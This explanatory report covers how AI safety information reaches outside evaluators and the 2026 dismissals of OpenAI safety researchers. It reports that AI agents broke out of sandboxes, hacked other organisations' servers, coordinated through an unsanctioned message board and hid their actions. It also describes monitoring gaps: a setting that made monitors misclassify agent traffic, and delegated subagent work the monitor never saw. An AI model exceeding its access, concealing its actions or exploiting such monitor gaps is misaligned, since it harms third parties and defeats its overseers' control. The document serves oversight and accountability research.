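# Dismissals of AI safety researchers, confidentiality rules and the flow of safety information to outside evaluators

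## How safety information leaves an AI company

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are known as frontier developers. Each employs safety staff to find out what a new model can do, how it misbehaves, how well its safeguards work and whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Non-public facts of this kind are safety information, and most of them stay inside the company. Staff sign confidentiality agreements that forbid them to reveal what is not public. Companies have ordinary reasons for requiring these agreements, since competitors want to know how a rival trains its models and attackers want to know where the safeguards fail.

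But some of the same information bears on whether other people are in danger, and those people have few other ways of getting it. Safety staff "see risks before anyone else", Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. So it matters a good deal to everyone else whom safety staff may tell, and what happens to them if they tell the wrong person.

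### What a released model does not reveal

Anyone can test a released model by asking it questions. Professional evaluators usually get somewhat more access, often to an early version before launch, but they too mostly send the model questions over the internet and read its answers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe most outside evaluation so far this way in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and argue that such evaluation misses the risks that arise inside the company.

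Developers use their newest models internally to write code and run experiments, often long before release, when nobody outside the company has seen how the models behave. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally got round the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own internal models had reached the internet from badly configured tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

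Some safety problems lie almost entirely outside the model. In March 2026 an outside evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The evaluator found a flaw that questioning a released model could not have revealed. Changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors would probably have missed that traffic.

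Outsiders also lack training records, which can include transcripts of what a model did during training, its written reasoning and the scores it received. Models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, so good conduct in a finished model has more than one possible explanation. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue, one of which is that training never gave the model an incentive to subvert its developer. An outsider who has only the finished model can look for symptoms of such an incentive, but needs the records to check the claim.

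Disagreement about a launch leaves no trace in the model. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, made the exchange public. The Times had seen the messages, but the claim that the company added no security measures afterwards comes from the workers. A warning also looks more convincing after an accident than it did when it arrived, and this one may have been among many. Still, someone judging whether OpenAI takes monitoring seriously would want to know about the emails, and could not have inferred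 them from using ChatGPT.

### One memo, five routes

Suppose Dana is an engineer at an imaginary frontier AI developer. She maintains the monitor, a separate AI model that reads what the company's agents do and flags anything harmful. She discovers that when one agent hands part of its task to another, the monitor never receives the second agent's work. She writes a two-page memo with the transcripts attached, pointing out that the company promises in its published safety policy to monitor all internal agents and that a launch is nine days away.

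#### A manager or the board

The obvious first person for Dana to send the memo to is her manager, and she doesn't need anyone's permission. A few colleagues learn of the flaw, and the manager decides whether to tell anyone else. The most likely bad outcome is that nothing happens. Some companies give staff a way around an unhelpful manager. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets staff report concerns through existing channels "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". A company's promise about its own conduct is, alone, weak evidence of how the channel works in practice.

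If the company demotes Dana because she wrote the memo, that is retaliation, which means punishing an employee for raising a safety concern or making a protected disclosure (discussed below). The demotion could still be legal, because there may be no law that covers a memo sent only to a manager.

Dana could also go over her manager's head to the board of directors, which can overrule the executives. At OpenAI, she would naturally go to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety. This may be risky even though the board is part of the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he wrote a memo about poor security, shared it with the board after a serious security incident, was reprimanded for sharing it, and was later fired for alleged leaking. The blogger thezvi, who summarised the account in *OpenAI #8*, warned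 that it was one side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week.

#### Publication by the company

The company may publish the information itself. Executives and lawyers choose what to release, and everyone can read it. Dana risks almost nothing, but she loses control over the wording. The company may cut her two pages to a sentence in the report that accompanies the launch, or leave them out.

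Companies do publish things that embarrass them. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic disclosed its three incidents without a leak forcing it to. But they chose to do so, and Nolan (2026) concluded in the Fortune article *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now the AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That seems normally true, but "alone" is slightly too strong, since the Times had printed its story about the ignored emails six days before the article.

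#### Authorised sharing with an evaluator

Authorised sharing means passing confidential information to an outsider with the company's permission, which may be written, oral or implied by the job. The outsider is typically a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety work.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research is a public benefit corporation, a business with a social purpose written into its charter. According to *About Apollo*, it concentrates on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Transluce describes itself in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as a nonprofit research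 lab that investigates how models behave, for instance whether they deceive or manipulate people. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named these three and a fourth organisation, Goodfire, as the first outsiders to join its programme of embedded assessments. In these evaluations, outside staff work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems and people.

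On this route the company decides what the evaluator may see and publish, usually through a contract. If Dana's employer has appointed her to answer an evaluator's questions about monitoring, she can send the memo as part of her job. The evaluator's staff learn of the flaw at once, and the public may learn of it later. Something like this followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on site for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) then reported publicly that the agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. However, Charnock and colleagues record that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

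Dana risks a disagreement with the company about how far her permission went. One of the attached transcripts might show the design of the company's next model. Or the evaluator might ring with a follow-up question, and Dana might answer without checking with anyone, as she has a dozen times before. She believes her job covers this. If the company disagrees, it will call her answer a leak, meaning a disclosure it has not authorised.

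Having evaluators on site probably makes such disagreements more likely. Charnock and colleagues expect that employees may tell visiting reviewers more in casual conversation than through documented channels, possibly including worries they have never raised with management. This is one of the attractions of on-site work for evaluators, but if someone later asks who allowed an employee to share what, there may be no written record.

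#### A government body

Dana can take the memo to a government body without asking anyone. The officials who receive it learn of the flaw and may keep it to themselves. This is a leak because nobody at the company authorised it. It may also be a protected disclosure, depending on what she disclosed, to whom and on what grounds. If it is, the law forbids punishing her for it.

It is unclear whether Dana qualifies for whistleblower protection. Her memo shows that the company is breaking its own safety policy, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that conduct of this kind can be clearly risky without violating any existing law. A statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking might not cover her. Her protection also depends on whether she reported to an official the statute covers and had reasonable grounds for what she reported. According to *Private Accountability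 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more than fifty federal statutes contain whistleblower protections, in addition to the one for the government's own employees. An employee has to work out which of them, if any, applies to her, and she may learn the answer only from a judge after she has lost her job.

Her information might also reach the government through the company's own reports. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires frontier developers to regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The company again decides how much of the flaw to describe in these summaries.

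#### The press or a public letter

Going to a reporter reaches the most people and generally puts the sender at the most risk. Once Dana talks, an editor decides what to print. Readers will include people who want to slip an agent past the monitor, so publishing the whole memo could cause the harm she is worried about. The company may also dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. These risks may explain why the workers who described the ignored emails at OpenAI did so anonymously.

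The writer of a signed public statement, by contrast, can leave out the company's secrets. The radio station KFGO reported in early 2026 that a researcher had left OpenAI after two years and explained why in a newspaper essay, citing "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Dana could likewise resign and write that she no longer trusts the way her company monitors its agents. If she has signed nothing that forbids criticism, this would not be a leak. But her readers would have no way to check whether she was right.

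### At-will employment and the question of motive

Employment in the United States is "at will" by default. Unless a contract or union agreement provides otherwise, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for a bad reason or no reason, without explanation, and the worker may quit just as freely. But legislatures have forbidden dismissal on grounds such as race and for certain kinds of whistleblowing, and courts in many states forbid it on a few other grounds, such as refusing to commit a crime. Montana is the only state that requires employers to have good cause for dismissal once a probation period is over.

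Dana's company might fire her three weeks after she sent the memo to the evaluator. If the law required good cause, the company would have to show that she broke a real rule and that the breach was serious enough to justify firing her. Under at-will employment, it has to show neither. The dismissal could be lawful even if Dana proved that the rule was vague, that her colleagues ignored it every week and that the flaw in the monitor was real. To challenge the dismissal, she needs a law that covers her disclosure and proof that the disclosure led to the firing. The vague rule and the company's failure to punish her colleagues would then be evidence that its stated reason was a pretext.

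When a company dismisses someone who raised safety concerns, it can nearly always give another reason, and sometimes that reason is true. KFGO relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The order of events fits both accounts, so readers can't tell from it alone which is true.

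Dismissals over disclosures are also hard to judge because the two sides may agree about what the employee did. "She sent confidential transcripts to an outsider" and "she warned an outsider about a failed safeguard" can describe the same email. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 allege the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. The employer holds the messages and investigation files that might show which account is right, and it can generally withhold them until a court or regulator orders their release.

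## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. The company attributes the dismissals to their handling of sensitive information, while Balesni believes it fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. News reports mostly treat the dismissals as one case, but the researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, so an explanation that is right for one may not be right for the other two.

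### From the Hugging Face break-in to the letter

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were seeking information that their task required, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR reported that the agents that hacked into companies that summer also tried to hide their actions. The chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a New York tech company, told Reuters that an OpenAI model had also exploited a customer's vulnerable code on Modal's platform, according to the news site Common Dreams. In October OpenAI was still reviewing what its agents had done and notifying the organisations concerned.

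On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led 28 members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI. They complained that it had yet to release the relevant logs, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), from Casar's office. METR published its investigation on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own account. When OpenAI replied to the lawmakers at the end of the month, it referred them to the work of METR and Redwood Research, according to a follow-up letter from Casar's office. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for that work. About a month later OpenAI dismissed him, by his account over the same dealings with METR whose results it had used to answer Congress.

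The trouble seems to have started with an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model, published on 1 September by The Information, a technology news site. Models like Astra write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and safety staff or a second model can read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers call a model "monitorable" if this reading reliably shows what it is doing. Astra reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

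Korbak, Balesni and Wang were natural suspects for a leak about OpenAI's model designs, whether or not they were involved. Before joining OpenAI they had started a position paper on monitorability with people from across the industry, and Korbak had since investigated why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models. In September, Free Press Journal reports, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research at the time and that the chats were set to delete messages after a chosen period.

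The public learned about the phones and the chats only in late October. When the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said in a statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers, who say they did not give the story to the press, said nothing publicly until 8 October. That day they published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, and each posted a short account on X. OpenAI replied on X the next day.

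### Korbak and his contact with METR

Korbak did his doctorate on using reinforcement learning to align language models, worked at Anthropic, and then joined OpenAI, where he studied monitorability and helped write the company's safety strategy. He says he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he responded that talking to METR was his job. He says that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, that he was given no other reason, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing.

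Nobody seems to dispute this, but an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it too much, as Dana might have done when she answered a follow-up question without checking with anyone. Korbak and colleagues make a more careful claim in their letter. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was working out its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time. If that is right, he acted in good faith under unsettled rules. That would not mean someone with authority approved each thing he told METR, and there may not have been time for that, since the visiting investigators had only six days on site.

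METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR on the firings. Its silence is hard to interpret because OpenAI was about to bring METR into its embedded assessment programme, which gave METR good reason to stay out of the dispute whichever side was right.

### Balesni and the talks between companies

In 2023 Balesni helped found Apollo Research, where he studied how AI systems come to act against their developers' intentions. At OpenAI he ran evaluations of model behaviour, worked on monitorability and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. His most relevant work here was an attempt to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. A company that gives up a faster but less readable design may fall behind its rivals unless they give it up too, so this work required talking to outsiders at length.

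OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to the post that NPR quotes. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not, because the firing was "pretextual".

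According to the letter, Balesni was discussing the project with board members and top executives, on the understanding that senior people supported it. He also kept his managers informed and "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". This implies that some documents did go to people outside the company, and that Balesni decided, at least in part, which details were sensitive. His managers may have approved his edits, or may have known only in general terms what he was doing. An executive who supported the negotiation could still have objected strongly to a document sent out during it.

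Sensitive details were probably also hard to remove from this material. A proposal that companies agree not to build a certain kind of model has to describe that kind of model well enough to make the agreement meaningful. If OpenAI had already built one, even a fairly abstract description might have given a rival useful information. Balesni could have removed every detail he thought sensitive and still have disclosed something OpenAI wanted kept confidential.

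Korbak and colleagues say that they were not the source of the leak to The Information and do not know who was. They also say that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own work on limits across companies. This is plausible but not strong evidence, because someone who wanted OpenAI to abandon a design might also have thought that publicity would help.

### Wang and the executive's inbox

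Wang's case has no obvious connection to outside evaluators. She interned on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019, later led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025 to co-lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. A July petition called Pacing the Frontier adopted the term, and 394 OpenAI employees signed it.

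Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She agrees that she had access, but says the company gave it to her so she could help with recruiting. She says that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it because she could not do so herself, but the department failed to. According to Wang, her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own and did not show which inbox they belonged to. She says she clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to cut off the access.

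Wang's explanation covers only one email, and OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, which could mean several violations each or several among the three, so her explanation may not be the whole story. If it is, dismissal looks like a remarkably harsh response to an accident that she reported herself. Her explanation is easy to check, because mail servers usually log which messages a user opens and when, and an IT department should have a record of her requests.

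### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's position has changed little since 1 October. It says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to the company, the violations amounted to a pattern of misconduct, and the researchers committed a serious breach of trust that went beyond what they had disclosed. It denies that raising safety concerns or speaking out played any part in the dismissals. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", the company wrote in a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). In the same statement, OpenAI praised the researchers' contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas, and called the outcome deeply sad.

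An unnamed research leader had already made the same denial in a memo to staff, which OpenAI later gave to reporters. The company told NPR that the memo went out on 7 October, the day before the letter appeared on X. The research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agrees with the researchers' recommendations, so the leadership had evidently seen them before the public did.

OpenAI has said much less about what the three did. The news site TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, how the dismissals came about and how the company protects staff who raise safety concerns. OpenAI did not answer any of these questions directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It also has not publicly confirmed or denied what Korbak, Balesni and Wang say it told them in private.

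OpenAI told reporters that the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such sharing was part of the problem but not all of it. Yet Forlini notes that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR when it spoke to Fortune. Korbak says such communication was the only reason he heard. OpenAI may have further findings about him that it never mentioned to him, or the other misconduct may concern only Wang and Balesni.

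A company can have legitimate reasons to be vague in public. It may want to protect its former employees' privacy, it may expect a lawsuit, and it can't describe a leaked secret without leaking it again. These reasons are weaker in a private conversation with the employee. Korbak already knows what he said to METR, so telling him which part broke the rules would have revealed no secret to him. Fear of a lawsuit could still explain the silence, since anything a manager says in an exit meeting might be used in court.

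The Signal chats are the most damaging detail to come out, and they are known from press reports, not from OpenAI's statements of 1 and 9 October. Disappearing messages look bad because they destroy the record of conversations the company had an interest in, but people who work on security often use them by habit, and staff who discuss dangerous AI capabilities have their own reasons not to leave copies on their phones. Redwood had supplied one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, so an employee working on the incident could have had an ordinary professional reason to message someone at Redwood. It would help to know whether OpenAI required staff to discuss work only on company systems, because the chats could then have broken a rule even if they contained nothing confidential.

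### The letter's recommendations

The researchers made three requests of OpenAI. The first was to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with ongoing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what auditors could see. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it named METR among them. This resolved the concern that METR would be dropped but left open whether auditors' access would be narrowed.

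They also asked OpenAI to keep its most advanced models monitorable. They argue that as long as safety depends on reading what a model writes, no developer should introduce changes that make this harder. OpenAI has reason to take the point seriously, since it said in late October that its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it. The company said it agreed with the "ethos" of the letter on this point and was investing heavily in the problem. It also said the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to make a commitment. This is much weaker than the promise the letter asks for, which is not to build less monitorable models.

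The letter's last recommendation was that OpenAI support open dialogue between its safety staff and outside researchers. The letter asks the company to reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns internally and externally, and to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". In the memo, the research leader agreed with the recommendations as a whole. If that agreement extends to this request, it is in tension with OpenAI's claim that the three broke clear policies, because a company with clear rules on working with outsiders would have little need to set them out. Both could be true if the policies were clear about what counts as secret but unclear about who could approve an exception.

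### What the two sides agree on

In this table, "agreed" means only that one side has stated something and the other has not publicly contradicted it, because OpenAI has replied to few of the researchers' specific claims.

| Matter | Agreed | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and METR | He was METR's technical contact | Whether he went beyond his job | Which communications OpenAI objected to |
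| Balesni's work across companies | He gave edited materials to outsiders | Whether he shared company secrets | Who received the materials and who had approved them |
| Wang and the inbox | She opened a sensitive email meant for an executive | Whether this was misconduct | How many such emails she opened, and what IT did about her requests |
| Signal chats with Greenblatt | Little, since the details come from press reports | Whether anyone sent him confidential information | What the deleted messages contained, and whether all three wrote to him |
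| Article in The Information | It prompted suspicion of a leak | Whether the three had any part in it; they deny it | Who the source was |
| Motive | All three had spoken publicly about AI safety | Whether this influenced the decision | Who made the decision and what they discussed |

Korbak and colleagues also mention rumours inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo". They say the company never raised this with them and that the allegation rests on a mistaken assumption. They don't explain what the memo was or what the mistake is, and OpenAI has not said whether the memo played any part in its decision.

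### Breach, retaliation or unclear rules

OpenAI may be telling the truth. An investigator looking for the source of one leak will read a lot of messages and may well find other violations. This would explain why OpenAI dismissed three people at the same time for largely unrelated reasons, and why its public statements do not accuse them of the leak that apparently started the investigation. OpenAI also had recent cause to worry about secrecy. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

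Outsiders have to take nearly all of this explanation on trust. Calling several violations a pattern adds no information until someone says what the violations were. OpenAI's critics and defenders can discuss only one specific act in any detail, Wang's opening of an email, and they know about that from her.

Retaliation would also explain why the three were dismissed together, since all were plausible targets if executives wanted to remove troublesome safety staff. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, reports that all three had posted on X in September about safety risks or the need to slow down. They had also campaigned inside the company for models whose workings outsiders could scrutinise, and two had worked on an investigation that produced an embarrassing public report.

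But several hundred other people at OpenAI had signed a petition to slow down AI and were not dismissed for it. This makes a general purge of critics unlikely, though it doesn't rule out retaliation, because the three were more prominent than most signatories. OpenAI also continued to work with METR, which counts against the idea that it wanted to punish all contact with evaluators. A narrower version of the retaliation theory is consistent with both facts. Executives might have been happy with outside evaluation under a contract they controlled, but unhappy with staff who had close relationships with evaluators that management couldn't supervise. Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI complained about how they communicated with outside groups, which fits this version quite well but also fits a sincere worry about secrets.

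The researchers rely on a third explanation, that the rules changed or had never been written down. They say they acted "within the working norms of the time" and that conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. This is believable for Korbak, because OpenAI had apparently never handled an investigation like METR's and staff probably had to improvise. It is fairly believable for Balesni, whose project depended on informal support from senior people. It explains almost nothing about Wang's case, because she says she read an executive's email by accident, not that doing so was normal.

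Unclear rules also can't fully explain any of the dismissals. When an employee breaks an unclear rule, a manager can explain it and ask the employee to follow it. OpenAI instead had a guard walk Korbak out of the building. Something made a warning seem inadequate, perhaps a serious loss of secrets, annoyance at an outspoken employee, or both. People who already find a colleague difficult are likely to judge an ambiguous act more severely, and they may sincerely believe they are only enforcing the policy.

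The public evidence suggests that unclear rules probably played some part in the dismissals of Korbak and Balesni. It is much less clear whether the two researchers did real damage to OpenAI's secrets or whether their outspokenness counted against them. Wang has given a detailed account and OpenAI only a general accusation, so the evidence slightly favours her until OpenAI produces its records.

### Records that could settle the matter

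Much of the missing evidence almost certainly exists. The most useful document for judging Korbak's dismissal would be whatever guidance OpenAI gave staff in the summer about dealing with METR. If it listed topics that were off limits and he discussed one of them, the company has a strong case. Korbak has a strong case if OpenAI wrote the rule in September and applied it to what he did in August. METR would have its own copies of any emails he sent it, so OpenAI does not control all the evidence.

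To assess Balesni's case, someone would need to compare the materials he sent out with the originals and read his exchanges with his managers. A message approving a particular document would be far better evidence for him than general encouragement. The Signal chats may be permanently lost. Greenblatt could say what he remembers of them, but he is not a disinterested witness.

None of this would rule out retaliation, because a company can punish a real violation for a bad reason. The best test of motive is how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. If a dozen employees had been using disappearing messages with outside researchers and the company dismissed only the ones who had criticised it in public, that would look like retaliation even if all twelve had broken the rules. The case for retaliation would look much weaker if the company had also dismissed an engineer with no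 known views on safety. It would also help to know how the security team chose whose phones to inspect, and whether the executives who decided on the dismissals had discussed the researchers' public statements beforehand.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they want to know what the three researchers shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offence. They also ask whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They want Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until there is independent oversight.

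The lawmakers call the three "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI fired for sharing information with an outside group. The researchers, however, say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and that their contact with outsiders was part of their work. Their defence is that the sharing was authorised. A claim of protected disclosure could fail if they disclosed nothing confidential.

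A letter from individual members of Congress can't force OpenAI to answer, and no reply appears to have become public by early December. No lawsuit by the researchers or response from the committees they wrote to appears to have become public either, although a private settlement, an arbitration or a complaint to a regulator could be under way without outsiders knowing. A lawsuit would probably do the most to make OpenAI's investigation files public.

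## Earlier dismissals of AI safety and ethics staff

OpenAI's quarrel with Korbak, Balesni and Wang resembles several earlier ones. Between December 2020 and January 2026, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI ended the employment of at least seven people who had worked on AI safety, ethics or policy. In most cases the company and the employee gave different reasons for the departure. No court appears to have ruled on any of them, so the last column of this table lists only what both sides accept or seems beyond dispute.

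| Person | What they said or shared, and with whom | Company's stated ground | Employee's account | Established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, December 2020 | A paper on the risks of language models, to a conference; a complaint, to an internal email group | She resigned | Google fired her for challenging how it handled the paper | She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her job at once |
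| Margaret Mitchell, Google, February 2021 | Thousands of files, to external accounts, according to Google | Breaches of conduct and security rules | She had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru | Google dismissed her; the files and their recipients remain unknown |
| Blake Lemoine, Google, July 2022 | Claims that a Google model was sentient, to the public | Persistent breaches of data security policy | Google acted against him over ethics concerns | He published conversations with the model |
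| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | A planning document, to three outside researchers; a security memo, to board members | Leaking | The document held nothing sensitive, and the memo made the penalty worse | He raised security concerns before OpenAI dismissed him |
| Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI, April 2024 | Unknown | Leaking, according to an unnamed source | None in public | Almost nothing |
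| Devin Kim, xAI, September 2025 | Safety complaints, to his supervisors | None in public | xAI fired him for the complaints | Nothing yet; he has sued |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Objections to a planned "adult mode", inside the company | Sex discrimination against a colleague | The allegation is false | OpenAI gave her this reason |

### Aschenbrenner's document and his memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its new superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The Information first reported his dismissal in April 2024, citing one unnamed source, and said it was unclear what he had leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It is unusually detailed, but he is the only source for nearly all of it.

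He told Patel that he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster, then sent the document to three outside researchers for comments, which he says people at OpenAI did all the time. The document linked to internal slides, but the outsiders couldn't open them. OpenAI called this a leak. When he pressed the company to name the confidential part, he says, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

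Aschenbrenner thinks the line revealed nothing, because OpenAI had announced a four-year plan for its superalignment work a couple of months before he wrote it. He has a point, but a company can give a research team four years without expecting AGI at the end of them, and a rival might like to know what OpenAI expected. He also says that Altman regularly discussed such timelines in public, and if so, a rival would have learned very little. If this line was the worst thing in the document, it was a poor reason to dismiss someone. He shared the document as an ordinary Google Doc from his work account, so OpenAI could probably still show what the three researchers were able to read.

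He said OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't at first remember who had received a document that was by then more than six months old. He said it also objected to his telling outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

Aschenbrenner says that a lawyer first asked for his views on AGI and government involvement, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. He says OpenAI went through his files and found the document only after that. This order makes it sound as if OpenAI already distrusted him and went looking for an offence. But he could see only his own part of the investigation, and OpenAI may have begun it over something he never heard about. Silicon UK, citing The Information, reported only that an internal investigation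 had preceded both dismissals.

His more serious claim concerns the security memo he wrote in 2023, which said OpenAI's defences were badly inadequate to stop foreign governments stealing its algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Colleagues and a couple of leaders mostly told him the memo was helpful. A major security incident a few weeks later led him to send it to a couple of board members, after which, he says, the human resources department gave him a formal warning. When OpenAI dismissed him months later, he says, it told him that the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning".

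He accepts that OpenAI named the shared document as the main offence, but says that the earlier warning decided the penalty. This is a narrower claim than saying OpenAI fired him for the memo. Many employers punish a second offence more heavily than a first, and that is not generally sinister, but here the first offence was telling the board, which is supposed to oversee the company, that the company's security was poor. If OpenAI did count that against him, the dismissal was partly a punishment for raising a security concern, even if the document also broke a rule.

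An OpenAI spokesperson said Aschenbrenner's concerns "did not lead to his separation", according to a New York Times story reprinted as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The story connected his memo with an early 2023 hack in which someone stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. Executives told the staff about the hack that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined.

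That rebuttal probably concerns the wrong incident, though it would otherwise be a good one. Aschenbrenner says the incident that prompted him to go to the board happened after he wrote the memo, so he must already have been working at OpenAI at the time. Patel later added a note to his transcript saying that an incident it had previously linked to was not the one Aschenbrenner meant. It remains unclear which incident he meant.

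The formal warning, if it exists, would be the most useful document to see because it would show what OpenAI objected to before either side had a position on the dismissal to defend. The company might have complained about his manner, which he admits was not always diplomatic, or about his bypassing executives. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it gave him a warning.

Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the letter in which most employees demanded Altman's return. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* concluded that, by his account, the company seemed to be looking for a reason to fire him. But OpenAI didn't need a reason. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the company could reasonably have said it no longer trusted him to follow the company line and parted with him amicably. OpenAI may have accused him of leaking because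 that was easier to defend to the remaining staff than a disagreement about security, or because it believed the accusation.

If his report of the exit meeting is accurate, OpenAI would probably not have dismissed him for the document alone. There is good reason to doubt his report, since he had an obvious interest in remembering the meeting that way. But his claim was specific, and OpenAI responded with a general denial when it could have addressed the details.

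The case also bears on the 2026 dispute, in which Balesni likewise said he had removed sensitive details before sharing materials. By mid-2024, anyone at OpenAI who had followed the news knew that the company might call a document a leak even after its writer had edited it for outsiders. This makes it somewhat harder for the three researchers to rely on the working norms of their time. It is also awkward for OpenAI, which had more than two years to write down who could approve such sharing. Its former staff were still asking it to do so in October 2026.

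### What happened to Pavel Izmailov

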